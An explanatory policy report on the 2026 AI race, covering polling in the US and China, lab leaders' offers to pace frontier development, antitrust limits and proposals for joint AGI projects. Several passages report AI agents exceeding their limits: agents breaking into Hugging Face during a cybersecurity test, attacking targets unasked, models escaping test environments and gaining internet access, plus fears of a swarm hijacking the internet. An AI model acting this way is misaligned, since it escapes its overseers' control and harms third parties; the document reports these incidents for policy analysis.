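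People can be optimistic about AI and still feel insecure. The share of Chinese workers who expected AI to replace their job rose from 43% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that optimism and fear can look the same among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone who rushes to learn AI because they dread being left behind may sound as enthusiastic as someone who loves the technology.

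Censorship is a bigger problem for questions about national policy than for questions about products. Chinese respondents may hide disagreement with the government, and censorship also limits the criticism they hear. Researchers can get around the first problem by giving half the sample a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one. People say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it. With this method, the political scientist Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues found 50–70% support for the Communist Party, compared with over 90% when they asked directly.

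Ipsos' questions about excitement and jobs are much less sensitive than that. But Ipsos published no Chinese figures for two questions that were more political, about using AI in political advertisements and for national defence. Those figures would have been more useful for judging whether people want a race.

Other surveys suggest that Chinese people see the United States as a rival for reasons that have little to do with AI. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) report in *Threat and Opportunity* that 73% of 2,506 Chinese respondents saw the United States as a threat to national security, mainly because of Taiwan and trade. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy found that respondents believed America was trying to contain China's development but supported economic cooperation. Someone could hold these views and want China to become self-reliant in chips without wanting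 it to build AGI first.

### Would people slow down if the rival did?

Pollsters have rarely asked people directly whether they want an AI race, so the evidence comes from related questions. In 2023, an open letter called on all labs worldwide to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites a YouGov poll in which about 60% of respondents supported the pause. This may be the closest American evidence, but respondents may not have expected Chinese labs to comply.

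CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, tested the worry about rivals more openly in a survey about weapons. It had Americans judge arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies an advantage, but 74% still supported the treaty. Support for limits on frontier AI might be weaker, because chatbots and medical research are more appealing than such weapons.

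The Change Research result supports the same conclusion. People who would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead should accept them more readily if China had to follow them too. But stricter rules wouldn't necessarily slow development much, so some of these people might still oppose a real slowdown.

In China, the best evidence comes from a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that 60.7% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while about 26% thought it would be safe regardless. Only 6% opposed government regulation, though the students ranked AI as the least likely of several possible causes of human extinction. Official policy also favours cooperation and regulation, so these were politically safe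 answers. However, the students' greatest concern was the use of AI for surveillance, which suggests they were willing to touch on sensitive subjects.

It is easier to agree that cooperation is necessary than to trust a rival to keep its word. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* (Li, 2026) finds that geopolitical competition affects which actors people trust to govern AI, although supporters of international cooperation are more trusting, even of rivals. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that respondents in the United States rated American dominance as very important but preferred multinational and public-private governance. When Gallup asked how America should develop AI, 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, and 14% preferred working alone. This result does not show support for a joint slowdown,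 because a coalition of allies could still race against China.

### Does opinion affect policy?

The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws is the clearest case of American policy matching public opinion. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* notes that most Americans wanted regulation, and that 17 Republican governors and many other state officials had opposed the moratorium. Senators may have been responding to voters, but also to governors who wanted to protect their own powers.

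President Trump's later order to challenge state AI laws in court was less in line with public opinion. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, only 16% of likely voters and 20% of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

Public opinion also cannot explain the administration's sudden changes of direction in 2026, such as Trump's reversal over early government access to new models. In several polls between January and September, about 60–70% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, while the administration's position changed. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that a White House economic adviser said the administration was considering requiring approval for new models, and that about a month later, in June, David Sacks warned that this could cause the US to lose the race to China.

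Trump has resisted a slowdown even though 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. He may be able to ignore their disapproval because dissatisfied voters have no obvious alternative. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. Voters may also care more about prices or immigration than about AI when they choose a candidate.

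Public opinion may have more effect on where companies can build. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became a prominent issue in several major election campaigns before the November 2026 midterms. Residents who object to a data centre's noise or electricity use can slow AI development even if they have no opinion about China, and they can influence a local council more easily than the White House.

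## What happened when rival labs offered to slow down in 2026?

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of one another. By early December, they had announced no common limit on speed. Anthropic had postponed a large training run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI had stopped some training after its models got out of their test environments. All four labs had also launched new models.

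The labs had a chance to slow down somewhat together, so this episode is the closest thing to a test of their motives. It is a rough test, because twelve weeks is a short time to change research plans.

### Conditional offers before September

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. In a joint session with him, Dario Amodei said he would also prefer to go more slowly but couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. He added that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

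Amodei was in effect predicting that it would be hard to get China to slow down and easy to get other American labs to. The government later allowed more chip sales to China, so nobody has tested his prediction under the conditions he set. But American labs still had a lead of some months, which gave them room to slow down a little together.

In June, Anthropic called for a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company gave few specifics, though it mentioned treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Anthropic wanted the leading labs to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep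 going full speed ahead".

In a passage quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, Anthropic also argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting a wider public debate. Lawfare quotes a similar statement from a leading lab, which expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

A conditional offer doesn't commit a lab to slowing down until its rivals accept, so a lab that had no wish to slow down could make one too. OpenAI's position changed more visibly. In July, some of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that the breach rattled Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of acceleration. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

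### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. The second was his alarm at the Hugging Face agents, which had attacked targets without being asked to and sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

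In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposed three steps.

| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each lab, with access like an employee's | Each lab by itself | Anthropic has started; OpenAI has promised to follow |
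| Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Competing labs, with legal help from governments | No announced limit on speed |
| Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate | The United States, China and others | A hotline for reporting AI incidents |

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, which does not require it to slow down. Evaluators can report that a lab is breaking its promises, but they cannot stop a training run. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, because governments can punish a bank that ignores its supervisors. Amodei did ask governments to require evaluators at other labs. Evaluators also matter for any later agreement, since labs have less reason to pace themselves if a rival can hide its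 progress.

Amodei wrote that in the second step, democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. The US government estimated that lead at roughly six to eight months, based on tests in 2026. The extra year or two he hoped for would therefore require either Chinese participation or a longer lead, which he wanted to secure through export controls.

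### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors that limit what they offer customers, even if each could lawfully make the same decision alone. A good purpose is not necessarily a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had argued its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. An agreement to improve models more slowly could face a similar objection, because subscribers might pay the same price for a product that improved less.

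Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the labs, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law to begin reassuring the public. He was right that a lab can begin alone, since it can admit evaluators without consulting its competitors. A shared limit on speed is harder, and Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages labs from cooperating on safety and that this problem is most severe for a coordinated pause.

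Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the leaders' public replies to Amodei amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer also fears that AI could kill everyone, and thinks private agreements between powerful companies would make this more likely. The plaintiffs do not object to the labs asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

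The labs' later launches make it hard to argue that subscribers had already lost much. But the lawsuit makes a real agreement riskier, because the plaintiffs could use that agreement as evidence.

Some critics believed the labs wanted an exemption for commercial reasons. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration accused them of "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. If Law360's description is accurate, the companies asked for much more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

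### How the other leaders replied

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to Amodei's essay, which came out at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

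Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the same access, in a reply quoted by the blogger Manton Reece. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing pacing in recent weeks, which helps explain his quick reply. None of the three replies specified how much to slow down or when to start.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would sell fewer chips if labs trained fewer models, did not endorse a slower pace. At the White House on 29 September, he said that trust and innovation "are not in conflict" and that "safety is how trust is earned". He could sincerely believe both statements and still want labs to build as fast as they can.

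Investors sold AI shares after the leaders' statements, so some of them evidently thought the labs might slow down. The fall in share prices is weak evidence of why the labs made the offer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares yet, and chip suppliers would lose orders in a slowdown even if the labs became more profitable by spending less.

In an interview with Fortune the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI had delayed its share sale because he thought it could do its safety work better while it was private. He was therefore not responding to the essay. OpenAI still needed investors, and within three weeks it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

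David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the offer was an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to favour established companies. But Sacks also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, so he was daring the labs to take a step he thought would harm the country.

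The test is also too strict. A lab that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might refuse to do so alone, because it could lose customers and influence without slowing its rivals. A purely commercial lab might accept a short delay to win public trust before new laws arrived.

### The response in Washington and Beijing

On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune. In May he had called off an order on early access to models, citing the American lead over China.

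China was also hostile, calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei's terms gave Beijing a reason for suspicion, because he wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept its chips from Chinese labs. If both countries then slowed by the same amount, the United States would stay ahead.

The two governments did agree on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit in September, and the White House took steps to set up the hotline. Amodei applauded this in a footnote to his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. Trump later rejected closer cooperation on safety.

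On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

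None of the reported terms limits the speed of training, research or releases. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests the government will not punish a company for breaking it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also backed building data centres rapidly and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

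The accord adopted much of Amodei's first step but not his second. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. A lab that signed would find it slightly harder to hide dangerous behaviour but could train its next model as quickly as before.

### Launches after the offer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made at least nine of their 28 main launches of 2026 in the twelve weeks after Amodei's essay, or about a third of the launches in a quarter of the time. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI cut prices almost simultaneously. The three companies, all signatories to the accord, launched models on three successive days around the signing.

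These launches show that competition for customers went on as usual, as did the big technology companies' spending and Anthropic's share sale. They do not show that the labs broke a promise. Labs had probably done much of the work on the September models before the offer, and Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast". A slowdown in training could also take months to affect releases.

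### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training more than once in 2026. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced a pause. In August, the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for success at tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

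OpenAI stopped without asking its rivals to do the same, so it was willing to fall slightly behind when its own systems were unsafe. It restarted without waiting for society or other labs to catch up. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI has built a central system for halting models. The pause was similar to a car company stopping a production line for repairs, which may not reduce the number of cars it builds that year.

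The September pause also left OpenAI's business mostly intact. While it lasted, the company released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and presented a new personal assistant at its annual developer conference. During Altman's speech there, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, incidents changed OpenAI's behaviour more than warnings did.

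### Anthropic's delay and the November sequel

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

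He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". He was measuring the delay against the gap between domestic competitors. The same delay would use up only about a fifth of the six-to-eight-month lead over China.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much the six-week delay slowed progress, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how advanced AI might develop. The median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2–3 days later, about 6% of the delay. Anthropic continued its research while it waited, so it could use any better methods it found once the training run began. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

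The commercial cost could be larger than the effect on safety if the finished model reaches customers six weeks late. But Anthropic was paying extra for computing power at short notice, and it may have used the idle chips to serve customers. Outsiders can't tell how much revenue the company gave up without knowing what it did with the chips.

Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60–90 days at first. The rule would slow recursive self-improvement while letting a lab sell the model during the wait.

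Lifland estimated how much each waiting period would delay two milestones if a lab used it for every improved model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The second milestone is delayed more because it comes later, after the wait has applied to more generations of models. These figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the lab keeps the rule throughout a period of very rapid progress. On these figures, a two-week wait that loses the lab few sales would slow dangerous progress more than a six-week delay to a training run.

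Amodei's proposed law would go further by requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and by letting the government block both public releases and training inside the labs. He still rejected a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

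### What the three motives predict

The table compares the main outcomes with the behaviour to expect if one motive dominated.

| Outcome | Geopolitical motive | Commercial motive | Prestige motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four American labs endorse a slowdown before China agrees to one | Fits only if the slowdown is shorter than the American lead | Fits, because the main competitors for customers all endorsed it | Fits poorly, because labs that were behind endorsed it too |
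| Launches and price cuts continue | Says little, since a country can lead without selling its best models | Fits well | Fits the launches, but not the price cuts |
| OpenAI pauses after its models escape | Fits if it feared attacks on American systems or theft | Fits if it feared lawsuits and lost customers | Says little |
| Anthropic delays a run without waiting for rivals | Fits, since secure weights are harder for China to steal | Fits only if the delay was cheap or won trust | Fits poorly, because a rival might take the lead |
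| The White House accepts audits but no speed limit | Fits | Fits if officials wanted economic growth | Fits if Trump wanted credit for American dominance |

The endorsements count against a strong geopolitical motive. People who thought China would dominate the world if it got ahead would have been more likely to demand a Chinese commitment first. Amodei proposed slowing only as far as the lead over China allowed, which partly weakens this evidence, but Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed his direction the same day without waiting for a commitment from Beijing.

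Competition with China also does not explain why the American labs failed to agree on a short joint slowdown in the autumn. If the government's estimates were right, they could all have slowed by three months and stayed ahead of China. The obstacles were domestic. The labs competed for the same customers, an agreement might have been illegal, and the administration opposed one. Contrary to what Amodei had said at Davos, agreement among the American labs proved hard even while China was behind.

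Fear of China in the White House may still have indirectly kept the labs in a commercial race that some of their leaders wanted to slow. The administration could have made an agreement easier by offering a waiver, and its allies cited China as a reason not to slow down.

Prestige explains less of the response. Labs trailing Anthropic had reason to resist an agreement that might preserve its lead, yet Musk was the first to endorse the idea. Leaders can also win recognition for being responsible. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) notes that Musk followed his endorsement with a reminder of his many years of warnings. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, which would give him a reason to oppose a slowdown even if it posed no security risk.

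### Alarm, a market lead or containment?

The Hugging Face breach and the July employee statement, "Pacing the Frontier", support the view that the leaders were sincerely alarmed. So do Anthropic's delay, which came before its rivals acted, and Amodei's proposal to let the government block his own company's training runs. But despite his alarm, Amodei slowed very little. One might expect a leader who thought a takeover of the internet was possible within a year to stop some capabilities research as well as one training run.

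One explanation, from Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Amodei has to believe careful management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, since otherwise he could not justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve it. Someone with that belief could be frightened and still think a few weeks are enough. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, and that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so is against its interests.

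Others suspect that Anthropic wanted to protect its market lead. Karpf points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was winning. An agreement that slowed every lab equally would have helped keep it in front. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggests a more devious, or at least more self-deceiving, motive in the title of *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026). On that view, Amodei could take credit for an offer he knew would fail.

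Anthropic's market lead explains Amodei's offer better than it explains the replies from Musk and Altman, who would not want to freeze a ranking with Anthropic at the top. They might want to save money, though, since a slowdown would let every lab spend less on training while it kept selling existing models. Berkowitz suggests that the labs may also have hoped to avoid a crackdown on terms they did not choose. Both motives are commercial, and the labs could have had either without lying about the danger.

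The third reading is that pacing was a way to contain China. Amodei included export controls in both essays, and Mowshowitz reports that the sequel endorsed three bills to tighten them. In the sequel, Amodei also argued that the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Containment explains why his plan put an agreement among democracies before one with China, and why Beijing disliked it. It does not explain the waiting period or the embedded evaluators, which limited American labs but not Chinese ones. If Amodei had only wanted to hold China back, he could have asked for the chip controls without changing Anthropic's own training schedule.

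## How much of the rivalry would a joint project absorb?

Merging the American labs would end most of the competition that kept them launching models through autumn 2026, but it might intensify the rivalry with China. A project that included China would need a ban on outside training to stop private companies from racing. Nobody has built frontier AI in any of these ways, so the comparison rests on written proposals and reasoning about incentives.

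### A merger of American labs

The congressional commission that called for an American Manhattan Project in 2024 wanted it to speed up AGI development. Its report, which Rendall and colleagues quote, describes a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government has since launched the much milder Genesis Mission, which *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes as connecting supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technology at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. One of the mission's architects compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but its goal is to double scientific productivity within ten years, and it leaves OpenAI, Anthropic and Google competing as before.

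Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what should happen if the government took over AGI development. She too expects the main aim to be building AGI before America's adversaries. But she advises the project's leaders to keep the option of slowing down, and proposes a board with legal power to refuse new training runs. A refusal would harm the project less than it would harm a lab today, because no American competitor could use the delay to overtake it.

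The research group Forethought considers rivalry between companies as well as with China in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper concludes that a merger would leave less racing among Western developers than good regulation would, but "maybe not a lot less". Teams inside the project could still race one another, much as OpenAI's founders fought over control of a single organisation in 2017. A merger would also end some useful competition, since labs look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals.

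Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of what a merger might achieve. Suppose four American teams and one Chinese team are racing, the range of capability *μ* is 1, and every team's enmity is 0.5. Each team then chooses a safety level of 0.40. If the four American teams merged and enmity stayed the same, both remaining teams would take full precautions, a safety level of 1. But if a contest between two national programmes doubled enmity to 1, safety would rise only to 0.50, and most of the merger's benefit would be lost.

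The merged project would have more chips than any lab has now. Forethought points out that a faster American project might race less, because a longer lead would give it more time to pause later. If the American lead is eight months and the merger makes American progress 25% faster, the lead would grow to 11 months after a year. But if China also sped up by 25%, it could cover the original gap in 6.4 months, so the lead would shrink and both countries would be closer to dangerous capabilities.

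Forethought thinks China would probably speed up and try harder to steal American models. It might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause. But the merger might not speed up American development at all, because one large project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies.

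Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it is very uncertain. It acknowledges that China may lack the chips to respond effectively. With about a tenth of America's computing power, China could mobilise everything it has and still fall further behind. Even so, American officials would probably treat such a mobilisation as proof that they were in a race.

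People in the industry have also discussed a single firm taking control. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told OpenAI staff about three proposals for developing AI safely. Its headline describes a possible ending in which one firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips used to train AI. A lab that thought a rival might do this would have a strong reason to hurry.

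### A project of allied democracies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after an international organisation that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to chipmaking, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The proposal treats competition between developers as dangerous, so members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project is also meant to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence.

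The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development, but thinks the speed is worth it if the developers gain enough control and a long enough lead to stop later.

Adding allies would absorb only slightly more commercial rivalry than merging the American labs alone, since most frontier labs are already American. The main gain would be that allies would no longer have reason to build their own AGI for fear of depending on Washington. The project would also create a new rivalry over its contract, because a company that failed to win it might have to stop developing frontier AI.

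Much of the project's pace would still depend on how afraid Americans were of China. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The major decisions listed include when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but not when to start a training run. The allies would influence speed mainly through a safety policy for more powerful models, which would also need a two-thirds majority.

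China could join, though not as a founder. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would receive a share of the profits and cheap access to the project's AI. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members. Beijing might see this as an ultimatum. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the strategy behind many plans of this kind, in which democracies first win the race and then press other countries to accept limits, so the race would continue until the democracies had won.

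*Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes spending €30–35 billion over three years so that Europe can catch up and depend less on foreign technology. The initial members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada. The project would add a developer without merging any of the American labs. Similarly, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" that would otherwise have to rely on the two leading countries.

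A new public lab might at least face less pressure itself. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* argues that a planned European non-profit would escape the commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish". However, private investors are meant to take over successful projects later, which would bring the commercial pressure back. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed to set up a joint lab with initial funding of over €1 billion. Anthropic pays SpaceX about that much for computing power every month, so the lab is unlikely to change the American companies' pace soon.

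### A project with both the United States and China

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single institution that alone would be allowed to develop advanced AI. They suggest that the United States and China could champion it, and that other countries could join and share the benefits. *Taking control* (2023) presents the consortium as an alternative to "a race between corporations", with companies as the main racers and governments having to stop them.

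Member countries would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power, and cloud companies would enforce the limit. The consortium would start with systems about as capable as existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving the first ones safe. It could wait for that proof because nobody else could lawfully overtake it.

Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan. Rendall and colleagues note that an international monopoly on AI faces some of the obstacles that have long held up international control of atomic energy. In 1946, the United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. A consortium would raise a similar problem, since the United States would have to share its lead in AI before it could be sure China had no secret programme.

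A secret programme would also become more valuable once everyone else had stopped. Inside the consortium, governments could compete over who directed the research and which scientists got access to it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has close ties to both the United States and China, but that would not settle who controlled the research.

Beijing does not appear to be racing to build superintelligence, and much of the geopolitical pressure on American labs therefore comes from fear of what China might do. A joint project with Chinese researchers would reduce that fear only if it convinced Americans that China was not building something else in secret.

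### Who would still compete?

| Design | Would end | Would continue | Might grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger of American labs | Contests among those labs for customers, staff and chips | Rivalry with China, foreign labs and any American firm outside the merger | A Chinese state programme, espionage, struggles over who runs the project |
| Allied democracies | The same contests, plus allies' reasons to build AGI separately | Rivalry with China and other non-members | Competition for the project's contracts, resentment in countries cut off from trade |
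| United States and China, with a worldwide ban on outside training | The open race to build frontier AI | Sales of permitted products, ordinary military rivalry | Secret programmes, struggles over who runs the project |
| United States and China, with no ban | Part of the rivalry between the two states | Commercial competition between private labs | Attempts by companies to beat the public project |

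A firm that can refuse to join a merger may profit from refusing, because it can win customers with a better model when the merged project slows down. According to Forethought's 2024 note, if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer could cover its costs even after splitting the revenue equally with the first. A merger would therefore need a ban to keep out new competitors.

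The US government might be able to create such a ban without buying the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act could let the president direct so much computing power to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though she notes that this use of the law is contentious. The Act also would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose open-weight models American customers could still download.

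Companies could still compete to sell products built on shared models, even if nobody trained a competing model. To limit the project's power, Forethought suggests restricting it to the first stage of training and to safety testing. The project would then have to share models almost as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. These companies could race to improve the models through further training. CFG argues that recent progress has depended heavily on this training, so a project that controlled only the first stage might leave much of the frontier race outside the project.

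The companies might also press the project for new models. A company that was losing customers would want the next model soon, hoping to adapt it better than its competitors. The project's managers would then face much of the commercial pressure that lab executives face now.

Dangerous training is hard to separate from ordinary business. Under Forethought's draft treaty for an Intelsat for AGI, members could train a model with more than 10^27 calculations only if they got approval and showed that they were not enabling it to automate much of AI research. But companies want models that write good software, a skill that also helps with AI research. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 calculations, a thousand times lower. A lower limit would stop more of the race, but it would also stop more ordinary products.

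### An illustration in numbers

The following numbers are an illustration and do not estimate the real strength of each motive. Suppose a lab's hurry is worth 100 units, of which 60 are commercial, 30 geopolitical and 10 from prestige, and that these add up. If *c*, *g* and *p* are the shares of each motive that survive a project, the hurry that remains is

60*c* + 30*g* + 10*p*.

Suppose a merger of American labs would leave a third of the commercial pressure, because outside firms would still compete and companies would still sell rival products built on the shared model. Suppose also that a project with allies would leave a quarter of that pressure, and a worldwide ban a sixth. A project with China would, we assume, leave a third of the geopolitical pressure, since each side would still worry about the other cheating. We also assume that the pressure from prestige would fall by half if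 the leading labs shared the credit.

| Design | Commercial | Geopolitical | Prestige | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint project | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| American merger | 20 | 30 | 5 | 55 |
| American merger, with geopolitical pressure up by half after China responds | 20 | 45 | 5 | 70 |
| Allied democracies | 15 | 30 | 5 | 50 |
| United States and China, with a ban | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| United States and China, with no ban | 60 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

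With these weights, merging the American labs reduces the rivalry more than an agreement with China that leaves private companies alone. China's response would have to raise geopolitical pressure to two and a half times its original level to cancel the merger's effect.

The result depends on the weights. If 60 units were geopolitical and 30 commercial, the merger would leave 75 units, while the project with China and no ban would leave 60. If China's response then increased geopolitical pressure by half, the merger would leave 105 units, more than having no project. The project with China and a ban would leave only 25 units with the first weights and 30 with the second, but it is also the hardest to negotiate.

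Now suppose that either commercial or geopolitical pressure alone is enough to keep a lab at full speed. For simplicity, in the next table a project removes a pressure completely or not at all.

| Pressure removed | Speed if the motives add up | Speed if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Commercial only | 40 | 100 |
| Geopolitical only | 70 | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In the last column, even a perfect merger of the American labs has no effect, because fear of China keeps the project at full speed. Nor does a perfect agreement with China if the labs keep competing for customers. Negotiating the two agreements one after the other is therefore politically risky, because the first would seem to have failed and governments might abandon it before they reached the second.

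### Would lighter measures do as much?

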